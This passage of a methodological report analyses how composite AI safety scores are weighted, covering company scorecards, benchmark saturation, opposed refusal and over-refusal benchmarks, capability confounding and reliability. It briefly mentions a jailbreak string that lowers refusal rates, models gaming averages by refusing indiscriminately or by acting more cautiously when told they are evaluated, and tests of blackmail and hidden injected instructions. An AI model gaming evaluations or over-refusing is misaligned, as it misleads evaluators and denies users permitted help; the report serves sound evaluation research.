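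Current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military use, has a slightly low variance share because it correlates least with the total. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a C− there, their best grade in any domain, while Meta gets a D− despite coming fourth overall. The domain stands out more when measured by squared correlation with the overall score, which is 0.67 for current harms and 0.98 for information sharing. This gives a discrepancy of 0.32 on the measure that Paruolo and colleagues use.

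Existential safety has the smallest variance share for a different reason, which is that its grades vary little. This domain covers how well companies are prepared for extreme risks from future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade is a D+ and six companies fail, so the domain adds little to the gaps between companies' total scores. Anthropic leads Mistral by 2.43 points when the totals are calculated from the letter grades, and existential safety contributes only 0.22 of those points. The domain still correlates strongly with the total because it separates the three leading companies from the other six. When the domains' squared correlations are rescaled to total 100%, its share is 17%, the same as its nominal weight.

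Rounding can't explain this result. Even if the three leaders were at the top of their bands on existential safety and the other six companies had zero, with the other domains kept at face value, existential safety's share would be less than 14%.

### Level contribution

Existential safety contributes little to the differences between companies' scores, but it lowers the scores considerably. An indicator's level contribution is how far it raises or lowers the scores relative to a benchmark, such as a straight A in every domain. We calculate it by multiplying the indicator's weight by the companies' average distance from the benchmark on that indicator.

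The average grade for existential safety is 0.4, which is 3.6 points below an A. Because the domain has a weight of one sixth, this lowers the average overall score by 0.6 points. The average overall score is 1.08, or 2.92 points below an A, so existential safety accounts for 20.5% of the shortfall, more than any other domain. That is almost twice its share of the variance. Information sharing accounts for the smallest share of the shortfall and an above-average share of the variance, because companies' grades in it are relatively high but vary widely.

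The two figures can be very different. If all nine companies got an F for existential safety, the domain's variance share would fall to zero, but its level contribution would rise. Removing the domain would then raise every company's score by the same percentage and leave the ranking unchanged. A reader who looked only at the ranking, or only at variance shares, could easily miss the industry's weakness on existential safety, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its main findings.

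The Future of Life Institute's earlier Winter 2025 edition shows the same pattern. Of the eight companies it graded, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D for existential safety and the other five failed. By the same calculation, existential safety accounts for 12% of the variance and 23% of the shortfall.

Level contributions are easier to calculate than variance shares because averages add up without cross terms, so we don't have to decide how to divide the covariance between indicators. We can also calculate them for a single company, whereas a variance share requires several. Existential safety accounts for 31% of Anthropic's shortfall from straight As because Anthropic does much better in other areas. It accounts for only 17% of Mistral's shortfall because Mistral fails almost everything.

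Within the dimensions of SaferAI's scores, a component's share of the variance can also differ from its share of the average shortfall from a perfect score. Searching for unknown risks has 5% of the weight and accounts for 6% of the shortfall, but none of the variance. Setting a risk tolerance accounts for 10% of the shortfall and 3% of the variance. All twelve companies get zero on three of the 65 criteria, so these three contribute nothing to the variance, although together they have 3.4% of the weight. One of them requires a risk tolerance stated entirely in numbers, as a probability multiplied by a severity.

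However, the results depend on the benchmark. Measured against a perfect 100%, SaferAI's four dimensions each account for between 24% and 26% of the shortfall, because companies score badly on all of them. Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion, but they give it as 51% in one place and 54% in another. The 51% figure uses a ceiling of 28% for the analysis dimension, which is OpenAI's score for the whole dimension, whereas combining the best marks on each criterion gives 39%.

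With that correction, identification accounts for 22% of the average company's shortfall from the peer ceiling, analysis for 16%, treatment for 24% and governance for 38%. Governance has the largest share because some companies have strong provisions that most others lack. Analysis has the smallest because even the best frameworks are weak on it, so copying them would not help much. A regulator who wants to know what companies could do now would probably prefer the peer ceiling as a benchmark, while one who wants to know how far the industry is from adequate risk management would use the full 100%.

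## Safety scores built from model benchmarks

In both company scorecards, every domain correlates positively with the total. Scores built from model benchmarks are harder to interpret, because they can combine tests that reward opposite behaviour and include tests that nearly every leading model passes.

### Two averages in use

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1 with a nominal weight of 20%. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, and AnthropicRedTeam contains attempts to draw out harmful answers in conversation. BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so a model loses marks for refusing harmless requests as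 well as for answering unsafe ones.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) published six models' results on all five benchmarks as evidence for its company index. The percentages below are new calculations from those results.

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Nominal weight | Variance share | Variance share if standardised | Share of the average shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40, 0.98 | 20% | 82% | 26% | 73% |
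| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92, 1.00 | 20% | 9% | 22% | 5% |
| BBQ | 0.93, 0.99 | 20% | 5% | 16% | 9% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.96, 1.00 | 20% | 4% | 26% | 5% |
| XSTest | 0.95, 0.99 | 20% | 0.5% | 11% | 7% |

Sorting these models by HarmBench score alone gives the same order as the leaderboard's average, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick trade places.

The other four benchmarks are close to saturation, the point at which models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them and its variance share falls to zero. Kaiyom and colleagues warned of potential saturation in 2024. Stanford AIMS's database entries *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest* now mark those three benchmarks as saturated in a later version of HELM Safety with 81 models. HarmBench can be saturated despite its wide range of scores among the six models, because a test can stop separating the best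 models from one another while still separating them from the rest.

A saturated benchmark keeps its nominal weight, so failing it still lowers a model's composite score. If GPT-5's XSTest score fell from 0.97 to 0.50, the model's average would drop by 0.09 and it would go from first place to fourth. XSTest's variance share is only 0.5% because none of these six models scores that badly on it.

Standardising the results would make the shares more equal, but it would also magnify small differences. The standard deviation is 23 points on HarmBench and 1.6 points on AnthropicRedTeam, so a 1.6-point lead on AnthropicRedTeam would offset a 23-point deficit on HarmBench. A 1.6-point difference might not recur if Stanford ran the test again.

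A better remedy for saturation is to make the test harder. HELM Safety gives models HarmBench's requests directly, whereas the original benchmark combines them with 16 kinds of attack. When Kaiyom and colleagues added one of these attacks, a string of apparent gibberish that can get around a model's refusals, the scores of nine models fell by 26% on average. Among the four models that did best without the attack, the range of scores grew from 13 points to 28, and the variance became more than five times as large. A publisher can therefore change an indicator's influence substantially without changing its weight.

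The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes another average, the Risk Index, on a dashboard it launched in late 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, so each has a nominal weight of one sixth. The tests cover

- answering biology questions that could help with weapons
- resisting jailbreaks
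- overconfidence on difficult academic questions
- giving false answers under pressure
- deception in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text-based adventure games

The last two both test how a model behaves in fictional stories. If they measure the same tendency, that tendency has a third of the weight. None of the six tests, as the newsletter describes them, penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. HELM Safety includes such a test, but it has almost no influence on the ranking of the six models above.

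Even a large variance share only describes differences in test results, which may not be proportional to differences in harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and reports that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore how severe a failure would be. It also notes that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

### What eight benchmarks have in common

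To find out how many different things safety benchmarks measure, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. They treated the models as test-takers and the 5,255 prompts in their eight benchmarks as exam questions. The method assumes that the probability of model m giving the rewarded response to question j is

P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's ability is θₘ, the question's difficulty is bⱼ, and aⱼ is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the probability rises with ability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of giving the rewarded response. "Ability" here means only a tendency to do what the benchmark rewards, which for a test like HarmBench is refusing.

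Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every question they kept, to find a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between abilities on different benchmarks. One factor explains 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%.

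The final factor analysis has three factors. The first, refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, at the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form the second factor, truthfulness, which has a correlation of only 0.01 with strictness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC form the third, contextual harm, which has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

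The evidence is strong for more than one factor but weaker for exactly three. Some of the statistical criteria favour two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly decide between two and three. The two benchmarks in the third factor are the only ones in the study that score responses by searching for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect this shared scoring method.

The factors don't match the benchmarks' stated purposes. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but they are spread over all three factors. A publisher therefore can't tell from the descriptions which benchmarks will duplicate one another.

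### Benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the two refusal tests with strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, have a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Suppose a publisher standardises the three benchmarks and weights them equally. With both negative correlations rounded to −0.7, the variance grid, leaving out the common factor of 1/9, is

| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Row total | Variance share | Squared correlation with the composite |
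|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 1 | 0.89 | −0.7 | 1.19 | 60% | 0.72 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 1 | −0.7 | 1.19 | 60% | 0.72 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1 | −0.4 | −20% | 0.08 |

OR-Bench-Hard has a correlation of −0.28 with the composite, so models with higher totals tend to be worse at answering harmless requests. An auditor who looked only at the squared correlation of 0.08 would miss this and probably conclude that the benchmark hardly matters.

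The score still rewards a model for answering harmless requests, even though OR-Bench-Hard has a negative share. The benchmark's weight is positive, so a model that improves on it while staying the same on the other two will gain. The benchmark is still useful if the publisher wants to discourage models from refusing everything. A model that is one standard deviation above average on both refusal tests would typically be 0.74 standard deviations below average on OR-Bench-Hard, which cancels more than a third of its lead. Without OR-Bench-Hard, the total in the grid would rise from 1.98 to 3.78, and the score would measure only refusal.

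The negative share shows that the two refusal tests outnumber OR-Bench-Hard. If the publisher removed SORRY-Bench, the other two benchmarks would each account for half the variance, even though their correlation is −0.7. With both refusal tests included, a model that refuses more gains on two benchmarks and loses only on OR-Bench-Hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that a model can raise an unweighted average by refusing indiscriminately.

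A cautious prompt might be enough to do this. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, the models' estimated HarmBench ability rose by a median of 1.69. On a question with a discrimination of 1, that would raise the chance of refusing from 50% to 84%. Their statistical checks combined signs of manipulation, namely improbable patterns of answers and jumps from a model's earlier results, and caught at least 94% of the runs with such prompts. The researchers did not test the checks on models trained to evade them.

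A publisher could give each benchmark a third of the variance by weighting each refusal test at 26.5% and OR-Bench-Hard at 47%. But the balanced score would still be a poor guide to both behaviours. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) proves that if two benchmarks have a correlation of −0.64, no composite with positive weights can have a correlation above 0.42 with both. In general, the limit is the square root of (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between the benchmarks. For a correlation of −0.7 the limit is 0.39, so no such composite could account for more than 15% of the variance in both benchmarks. Publishing the two results separately, as the Sustainable Society Index came to do with its conflicting domains, avoids this problem.

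### Reversing a benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also examined how well a short test can replace a full composite. For seven composites, they picked 25 questions, choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers. They compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking from all the questions.

| Composite | Average correlation between its benchmarks | Rank correlation of the 25-question test with the full composite |
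|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, as published | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard, TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard as published | −0.18 | 0.79 |

A composite is easier to recover from a few questions when its benchmarks agree more. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.93, but seven overlapping composites are weak evidence for a general rule. The first and last rows are more convincing because they use the same benchmarks and differ only in the direction of one. When benchmarks point in opposite directions, much of what they have in common cancels out, and the average depends more on the peculiarities of each test.

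The average of all eight benchmarks has the same problem. The average correlation between benchmarks is only 0.10, so a benchmark's correlation with the standardised composite averages 0.46, compared with 0.35 for eight unrelated tests. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard helps here too. With 25 questions picked at random, it raises the rank correlation with the full composite from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any method for choosing better questions achieved.

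Reversing OR-Bench-Hard improves the refusal composite statistically. Its variance becomes nearly four times as large, and the three variance shares become 34%, 34% and 32%. But the reversal also rewards models for refusing harmless requests instead of answering them, so a model that refused everything would get the highest possible score. The reversed composite is a good measure of how strict a model is, which is how Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use it, but using it as a safety score would mean assuming that strictness is always good.

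Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call a composite of opposed benchmarks incoherent, which is fair if the composite is meant to measure a single trait. But a publisher may value both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and low correlations between the two are no reason to avoid combining them. The publisher still has to say how much of one is worth giving up for the other, which can't be determined from correlations.

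### Counting the same behaviour twice

Including two benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing can distort a score even when no benchmarks are negatively correlated. If a publisher averages three standardised benchmarks, two of them may test refusal and have a correlation of 0.89, while the third tests truthfulness and is uncorrelated with both. The rows of the correlation matrix then sum to 1.89, 1.89 and 1, so refusal accounts for 79% of the score's variance. With only one refusal test, it would account for half. Relative to truthfulness, the second refusal test doubles refusal's weight but almost quadruples its contribution to the variance, because that contribution includes twice the covariance between the two refusal tests.

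Capability leaderboards have the same problem. Sha and Zhao studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compares language models on six benchmarks of general ability. Two of these, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96, which Sha and Zhao call "double-weighting a single axis". They measure duplication by effective dimensionality, which is the square of the sum of the variances along a data set's principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. The leaderboard's effective dimensionality is 1.7, on a scale from 1 for six copies of one benchmark to 6 for six unrelated standardised benchmarks.

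Effective dimensionality can't show whether benchmarks agree or oppose each other, because it stays the same when a benchmark's scores are reversed. The three refusal benchmarks have an effective dimensionality of 1.4 whichever way OR-Bench-Hard is scored, so a publisher could mistake OR-Bench-Hard for a redundant test and remove the only check on excessive refusal.

Whether two benchmarks correlate positively or negatively may also depend on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark in one set of 188 models, but about +0.5 across all 4,576 models. They attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models tend to do better on both tests.

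### Capability as a shared cause

Safety benchmarks may also correlate because several of them depend on general capability, the knowledge and reasoning that help a model on most tests. Suppose a publisher averages five standardised safety benchmarks. Three of them have a correlation of 0.8 with capability and nothing else in common, so their correlations with one another are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The other two are unrelated to capability, to each other and to the first three. The row totals are 2.28 for each of the first three and 1 for each of the others, so their variance shares are 26% and 11% each, respectively. Capability alone would predict 65% of the variance of this score, although it is not one of the indicators. The variance shares correctly describe which benchmarks separate the models, but they can't show that the three largest have a common cause outside the formula.

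In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation among 26 chat models as possible. They then compared this score with various safety benchmarks. Its rank correlation was 0.82 with ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, and 0.81 with TruthfulQA. By comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. They warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

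Other benchmarks in the same study correlated negatively with capability. These included one for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.67), and MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and harmful behaviour in text-based games (−0.50). Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge track capability more than benchmarks of behaviour do, but advise measuring the correlation each time.

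Most of the research since then supports that advice. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records, has a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. The correlation is only 0.16 for specificity, the proportion of safe records correctly called safe. How much R-Judge scores reflect capability therefore depends greatly on how the answers are scored.

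R-Judge's influence in a composite depends heavily on which measure is used to score it. Wang and colleagues publish scores for 18 models on R-Judge and two other benchmarks. InjecAgent tests whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. In an equally weighted average of the three, R-Judge would account for 18% of the variance if scored by balanced accuracy and 49% if scored by specificity, which varies much more between models. R-Judge's official measure is F1, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher F1 than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored on it.

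Capability can also make a model look less safe. AgentHarm counts a result as safe if the agent tries a harmful task and fails, so a weak model can score well because it can't complete the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score among the 18 models and is one of the weakest on a test of graduate-level science.

Wang and colleagues also compared a capability score, built from two knowledge tests, with the models' behavior in three other settings. The score's rank correlation with completing ordinary customer-service tasks was 0.60. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models but −0.16 across 40. Its correlation with resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Chance could explain these shifts, so the larger samples don't show that the relationship has changed. The results also don't support a general rule that more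 capable models are safer or less safe.

Other recent comparisons find that capability is a poor guide to behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions as agents, and describes this inclination as largely decoupled from general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models it tested, had one of the worst results. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest capability score by 0.54 points, but its average for avoiding harm is barely above that of Kimi K2.6, whose capability score is 1.06 points lower. When the Center for AI Safety's dashboard launched, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability but ninth on the Risk Index.

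*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that, across ten models in ten languages, general knowledge has a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks and 0.84 with cultural sensitivity. After subtracting each model's and each language's average, the correlations shrink to −0.03 and 0.23. A model is therefore hardly any safer in the languages where it is relatively knowledgeable. However, subtracting the averages also removes the differences between models that a leaderboard ranks, and capability could still explain some of those.

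Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability. How much a high correlation matters depends on who is using the score. A company choosing a model for its customers may not care whether the model gives fewer false answers because of safety research or because it knows more. But a score that rises with capability could seriously mislead a regulator who wants to know whether a developer's safety work is keeping pace with its models.

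## How reliable the shares are

Governance accounts for 32% of the variance on SaferAI's scorecard. That figure is exact for the twelve companies and the scores they received, but it may not hold more widely. It might depend on one unusual company, on errors in the scores, or on which companies SaferAI chose to include.

### Leaving out one company

A simple check is to remove each company in turn and recalculate the shares. The figures below are new calculations from Stelling and colleagues' scores, in percent except for the last row.

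| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve companies | 20 | 17 | 31 | 32 |
| Without Anthropic | 23 | 22 | 30 | 26 |
| Without OpenAI | 18 | 16 | 31 | 35 |
| Without both | 19 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Range when one company is left out | 18–23 | 15–22 | 30–34 | 26–35 |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Governance's extra influence comes largely from Anthropic, whose governance score of 49 is 11 points above the next highest. Without Anthropic, governance's share is almost the same as its nominal weight of 25%. Removing both leaders cuts the variance of the overall score by 60%. Analysis, which had the smallest share, then accounts for a quarter of the remaining variance.

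The standard errors come from the jackknife, which recalculates each share with one company left out at a time. It adds up the squared distances of the recalculated shares from their average, multiplies the sum by 11/12 for twelve companies, and takes the square root. Governance's share is 7 points above its nominal weight, which is about one standard error and therefore weak evidence of a lasting imbalance. Treatment's share is only 6 points above its weight, but that is nearly two standard errors. The jackknife is itself rough with twelve companies, so these comparisons are only a guide.

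A statement about a single edition, such as how much governance contributed to the gaps in March 2026, needs no standard error. SaferAI's twelve companies, or the nine that the Future of Life Institute grades, are then the whole population, not a random sample from a larger group, so there is nothing to estimate. But a publisher who changes a weight because of a share is making a prediction about the next edition, when the scores will be different, so the standard error matters. For example, SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic, the company with the most effect on the shares, released version 3 in February 2026.

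Statistics chosen because they look extreme in one cohort also tend to be less extreme in the next. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and estimated in each half how sharply each test question separates the models. The 25 sharpest AdvBench questions in one half kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness in the other. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. A publisher could similarly correct only part of an apparent imbalance in variance shares.

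### From one edition to the next

The Future of Life Institute has published enough grades to compare two editions. All the shares below are approximate because the institute gives only letter grades for domains.

| Domain | Winter 2025, eight companies | Summer 2026, same eight | Summer 2026, all nine | Summer 2026, range when one is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 21.4% | 19.2% | 18.9% | 17.9–21.3% |
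| Current harms | 12.3% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 13.1–15.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 19.8% | 16.8% | 17.5% | 16.6–18.4% |
| Existential safety | 11.8% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 9.8–11.4% |
| Governance | 15.3% | 20.4% | 19.8% | 17.8–20.7% |
| Information sharing | 19.4% | 19.1% | 18.5% | 18.1–19.1% |

Leaving out one company changes these shares much less than it changes SaferAI's, because all six domains correlate strongly with the overall score. Existential safety has the smallest share in both editions, no matter which company is left out, although in Winter 2025 its share was only half a point below that of current harms.

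Governance's share changed most, rising by 4.5 points between editions. Among the eight companies in both editions it rose by 5.1 points, so the addition of Mistral doesn't explain the rise. In the Winter 2025 edition, the five lower-ranked companies all got a D or D+ for governance. In Summer 2026, three of them got an F and one got a D−, while Anthropic went up from a B− to a B. The standard deviation of the governance grades therefore rose from 0.67 to 1.10.

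The companies' governance may have diverged, or the graders may have become harsher towards the weaker companies. Two reviewers left the panel between the editions and one joined, and the Future of Life Institute gave the panel new material on US state laws. The published grades aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Governance's earlier share lies outside the range found for Summer 2026 by leaving out one company at a time, so this method can understate how much a share will change.

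The eight companies' overall scores correlate at 0.96 between the two editions, mainly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are far ahead in both. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.14. Those five were within 0.19 points of one another in Winter 2025, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

### Measurement error

Measuring an unchanged cohort a second time would give somewhat different scores. In test theory, each observed score is a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average over many repetitions. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, an indicator's variance is the sum of its true variance, also called reliable variance, and its error variance. The indicator's reliability is the proportion of its variance that is reliable. A reliability of 0.9 means that 90% of the variance comes from differences in true scores, which would recur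 if the cohort were measured again.

An indicator can have a large variance share mainly because it is noisy. Suppose a score adds two uncorrelated indicators with equal weights and equal observed variances, one with a reliability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5:

| | First indicator | Second indicator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed variance | 1.0 (50%) | 1.0 (50%) | 2.0 |
| Reliable variance | 0.9 (64%) | 0.5 (36%) | 1.4 |
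| Error variance | 0.1 (17%) | 0.5 (83%) | 0.6 |

The indicators have equal shares of the observed variance, but the second accounts for only about a third of the lasting differences between systems and for most of the noise. The composite's reliability is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7.

Charles Mosier published a general formula for the reliability of a weighted composite in 1943. If ρᵢ is the reliability of indicator i, and errors on different indicators are uncorrelated, then

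reliability of y = 1 − Σ wᵢ² Var(xᵢ)(1 − ρᵢ) / Var(y)

The sum contains only squared terms because uncorrelated errors don't contribute to the covariances. Error therefore inflates only the diagonal cells of the variance grid. If the two indicators above had a correlation of 0.4, their reliable row totals would be 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The reliable shares would be 59% and 41%, closer together than before, and the composite's reliability would rise to 0.79. The error shares would still be 17% and 83%.

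Standardising makes unreliable indicators more influential. In the toy score of three models, truthfulness is close to 60% and has a variance of only 4. If the publisher had measured it with the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the choice of questions alone could produce a variance of up to 60 × 40 / 817 = 2.9, so up to three quarters of the observed variance could be noise. These are upper limits because all the models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for everyone doesn't affect the gaps between them. Standardising would give truthfulness the same spread as refusal, whose variance before standardising is 100.

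Error also weakens correlations, so publishers who calculate weights from them can end up giving noisy indicators more weight. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose three indicators all have true correlations of 0.8, but one has a reliability of 0.5 and the other two are perfectly reliable. The noisy indicator's observed correlations with the others are 0.57. To make all three indicators correlate equally with the composite, the purely analytic formula would give the noisy one a weight of 43% and the others 28% each. Equal variance shares would raise the noisy indicator's weight much less, to 35%, with 32% for each of the others.

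### What counts as a repetition

Reliability depends on which parts of the measurement are repeated. In generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, the analyst names an object of measurement, such as a model, and the conditions that could have been different, such as the test questions, the judge or the run. The analyst then uses repeated measurements to estimate how much variance comes from the models, from each condition, and from combinations of the two.

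A judge who is equally strict with every model shifts all the scores and leaves the gaps unchanged. A judge who is strict only with some models changes the gaps. For a ranking, the theory counts only the second kind of variation as error, and the reliability coefficient is

G = true variance / (true variance + error variance that changes the gaps)

Variance shares likewise depend only on the gaps, whereas a company's grade against an absolute standard is affected by both kinds of error.

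Running the same test again reveals only part of the error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' responses, explains that agreement between runs generalises only to the same judge model with the same prompt. If that judge consistently favours certain answers, every run will repeat the bias. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds that the same variation can be signal for one purpose and error for another. If a model works especially well with a particular scaffold (the software that gives it tools or divides up its tasks), that matters to a company choosing a complete system, but it is error for someone ranking models regardless of scaffold.

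The multivariate version of the theory keeps a composite's indicators separate and produces one variance grid for their true scores and another for their errors. Dividing each row total by its grid's sum gives every indicator two effective weights, one for true variance and one for error variance, as in the two-indicator example. The error grid can include covariances between the indicators' errors, which Mosier's formula leaves out. These matter if one judge scores several indicators and makes similar mistakes about the same model on all of them. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook covers this method, and Michael Kane and Susan Case examined the reliability and validity of weighted composites in 2004.

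### How noisy AI evaluations are

Averages over many questions are usually stable, even though single test results often change between runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on the same answers in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general helpfulness. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the average moved by only about a point. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of individual tests had the same verdict in all three runs, but the reliability calculated from two halves of the full test was 0.98. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests safety in conversations that include images, scored the same outputs three times and found very little variation for most models.

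Small errors matter when scores are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge's ratings ten times and found that the uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. *MARO* (2026) cites 2025 findings that variation between runs can change model rankings and that reported improvements on small benchmarks can be no larger than that variation.

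Indicators of rare or critical behaviour may be much noisier. *EMPATH* (2026) tests chatbots that give emotional support, and one of its measures is whether they tell a user in crisis where to get help. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 2 and 10 on this measure in five runs, although its results were the steadiest overall. A benchmark that runs each model only once could therefore record an excellent or a very poor result. More runs make scores more stable. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a safety score on a 100-point scale was stable to within about one point after ten runs, and most of the improvement came in the first five.

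Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses again from the same models and found that the median model's scored result changed on 2.8% of questions in Do-Not-Answer and on 25% in TruthfulQA, whose scoring method is sensitive to small changes in wording. Many of these changes cancel out in an average, so the percentages are not reliabilities, but they suggest that equal observed shares for the two benchmarks could contain very different amounts of noise. One model's results also changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions over two months, when the researchers expected 2%. The company serving it had probably changed the model without changing its name, so an old result and a new one may not measure the same system.

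Changing the measurement method usually affects results more than repeating the same measurement. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), one judge's agreement with the correct verdicts varied by at most 0.6 points as its randomness setting changed, but fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points when a one-sentence instruction replaced a structured scoring guide. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, along with the scoring method each format needs, changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Such changes alter the variance shares only when they affect models unequally, which they often do. On a sycophancy benchmark, a scaffold that splits up the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

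### A low reliability for a safety composite

Gringras also estimated G for a composite of four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. The estimate is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, based on five models and four ways of running them. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and including data that the main analysis excluded lowers it to zero. Gringras concludes that the interval is too wide to justify using a single composite in decisions about releasing a model.

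The largest source of error that the estimate counts, at 59% of the random variance, is that different models do well on different benchmarks. This counts as error only if the four benchmarks stand in for all the safety benchmarks that a publisher might have chosen. *AI Cartography* (2026) treats benchmarks this way when it defines a coefficient for averages of six. A publisher who wants to measure exactly these four behaviours would count the differences as true variance, and the reliability could be much higher. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the differences between the composites would disappear if someone reran the same four benchmarks.

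Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. The extra benchmarks account for nearly all of the improvement. A G of 0.25 implies about three times as much error as true variance, and averaging across three times as many benchmarks would reduce the error to about the size of the true variance, for a G of 0.5. By the same reasoning, a G of 0.8 would require nearly 50 benchmarks. These projections are very uncertain because the interval for G starts at zero.

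### Reviewers of company scorecards

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot estimate how much its reviewers disagree. Suppose three reviewers grade each domain, which was the minimum number in the Winter 2025 edition, and their errors have a standard deviation of half a grade point. The average of the three grades then has an error variance of 0.25 / 3 ≈ 0.08. For the Summer 2026 grades, this implies a reliability of 0.93 for governance but only 0.77 for existential safety, because the observed grades vary less there.

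If the errors are independent between domains, the overall score has a reliability of 0.98, and no domain's reliable share differs from its observed share by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the variance comes from covariance between domains, which independent errors don't change. If each reviewer is instead too generous or too harsh to a company by the same amount in all six domains, the overall reliability falls to 0.90, and existential safety's reliable share is 10.0% instead of 10.7%. Reviewer error of this size is therefore unlikely to explain existential safety's small influence on the ranking.

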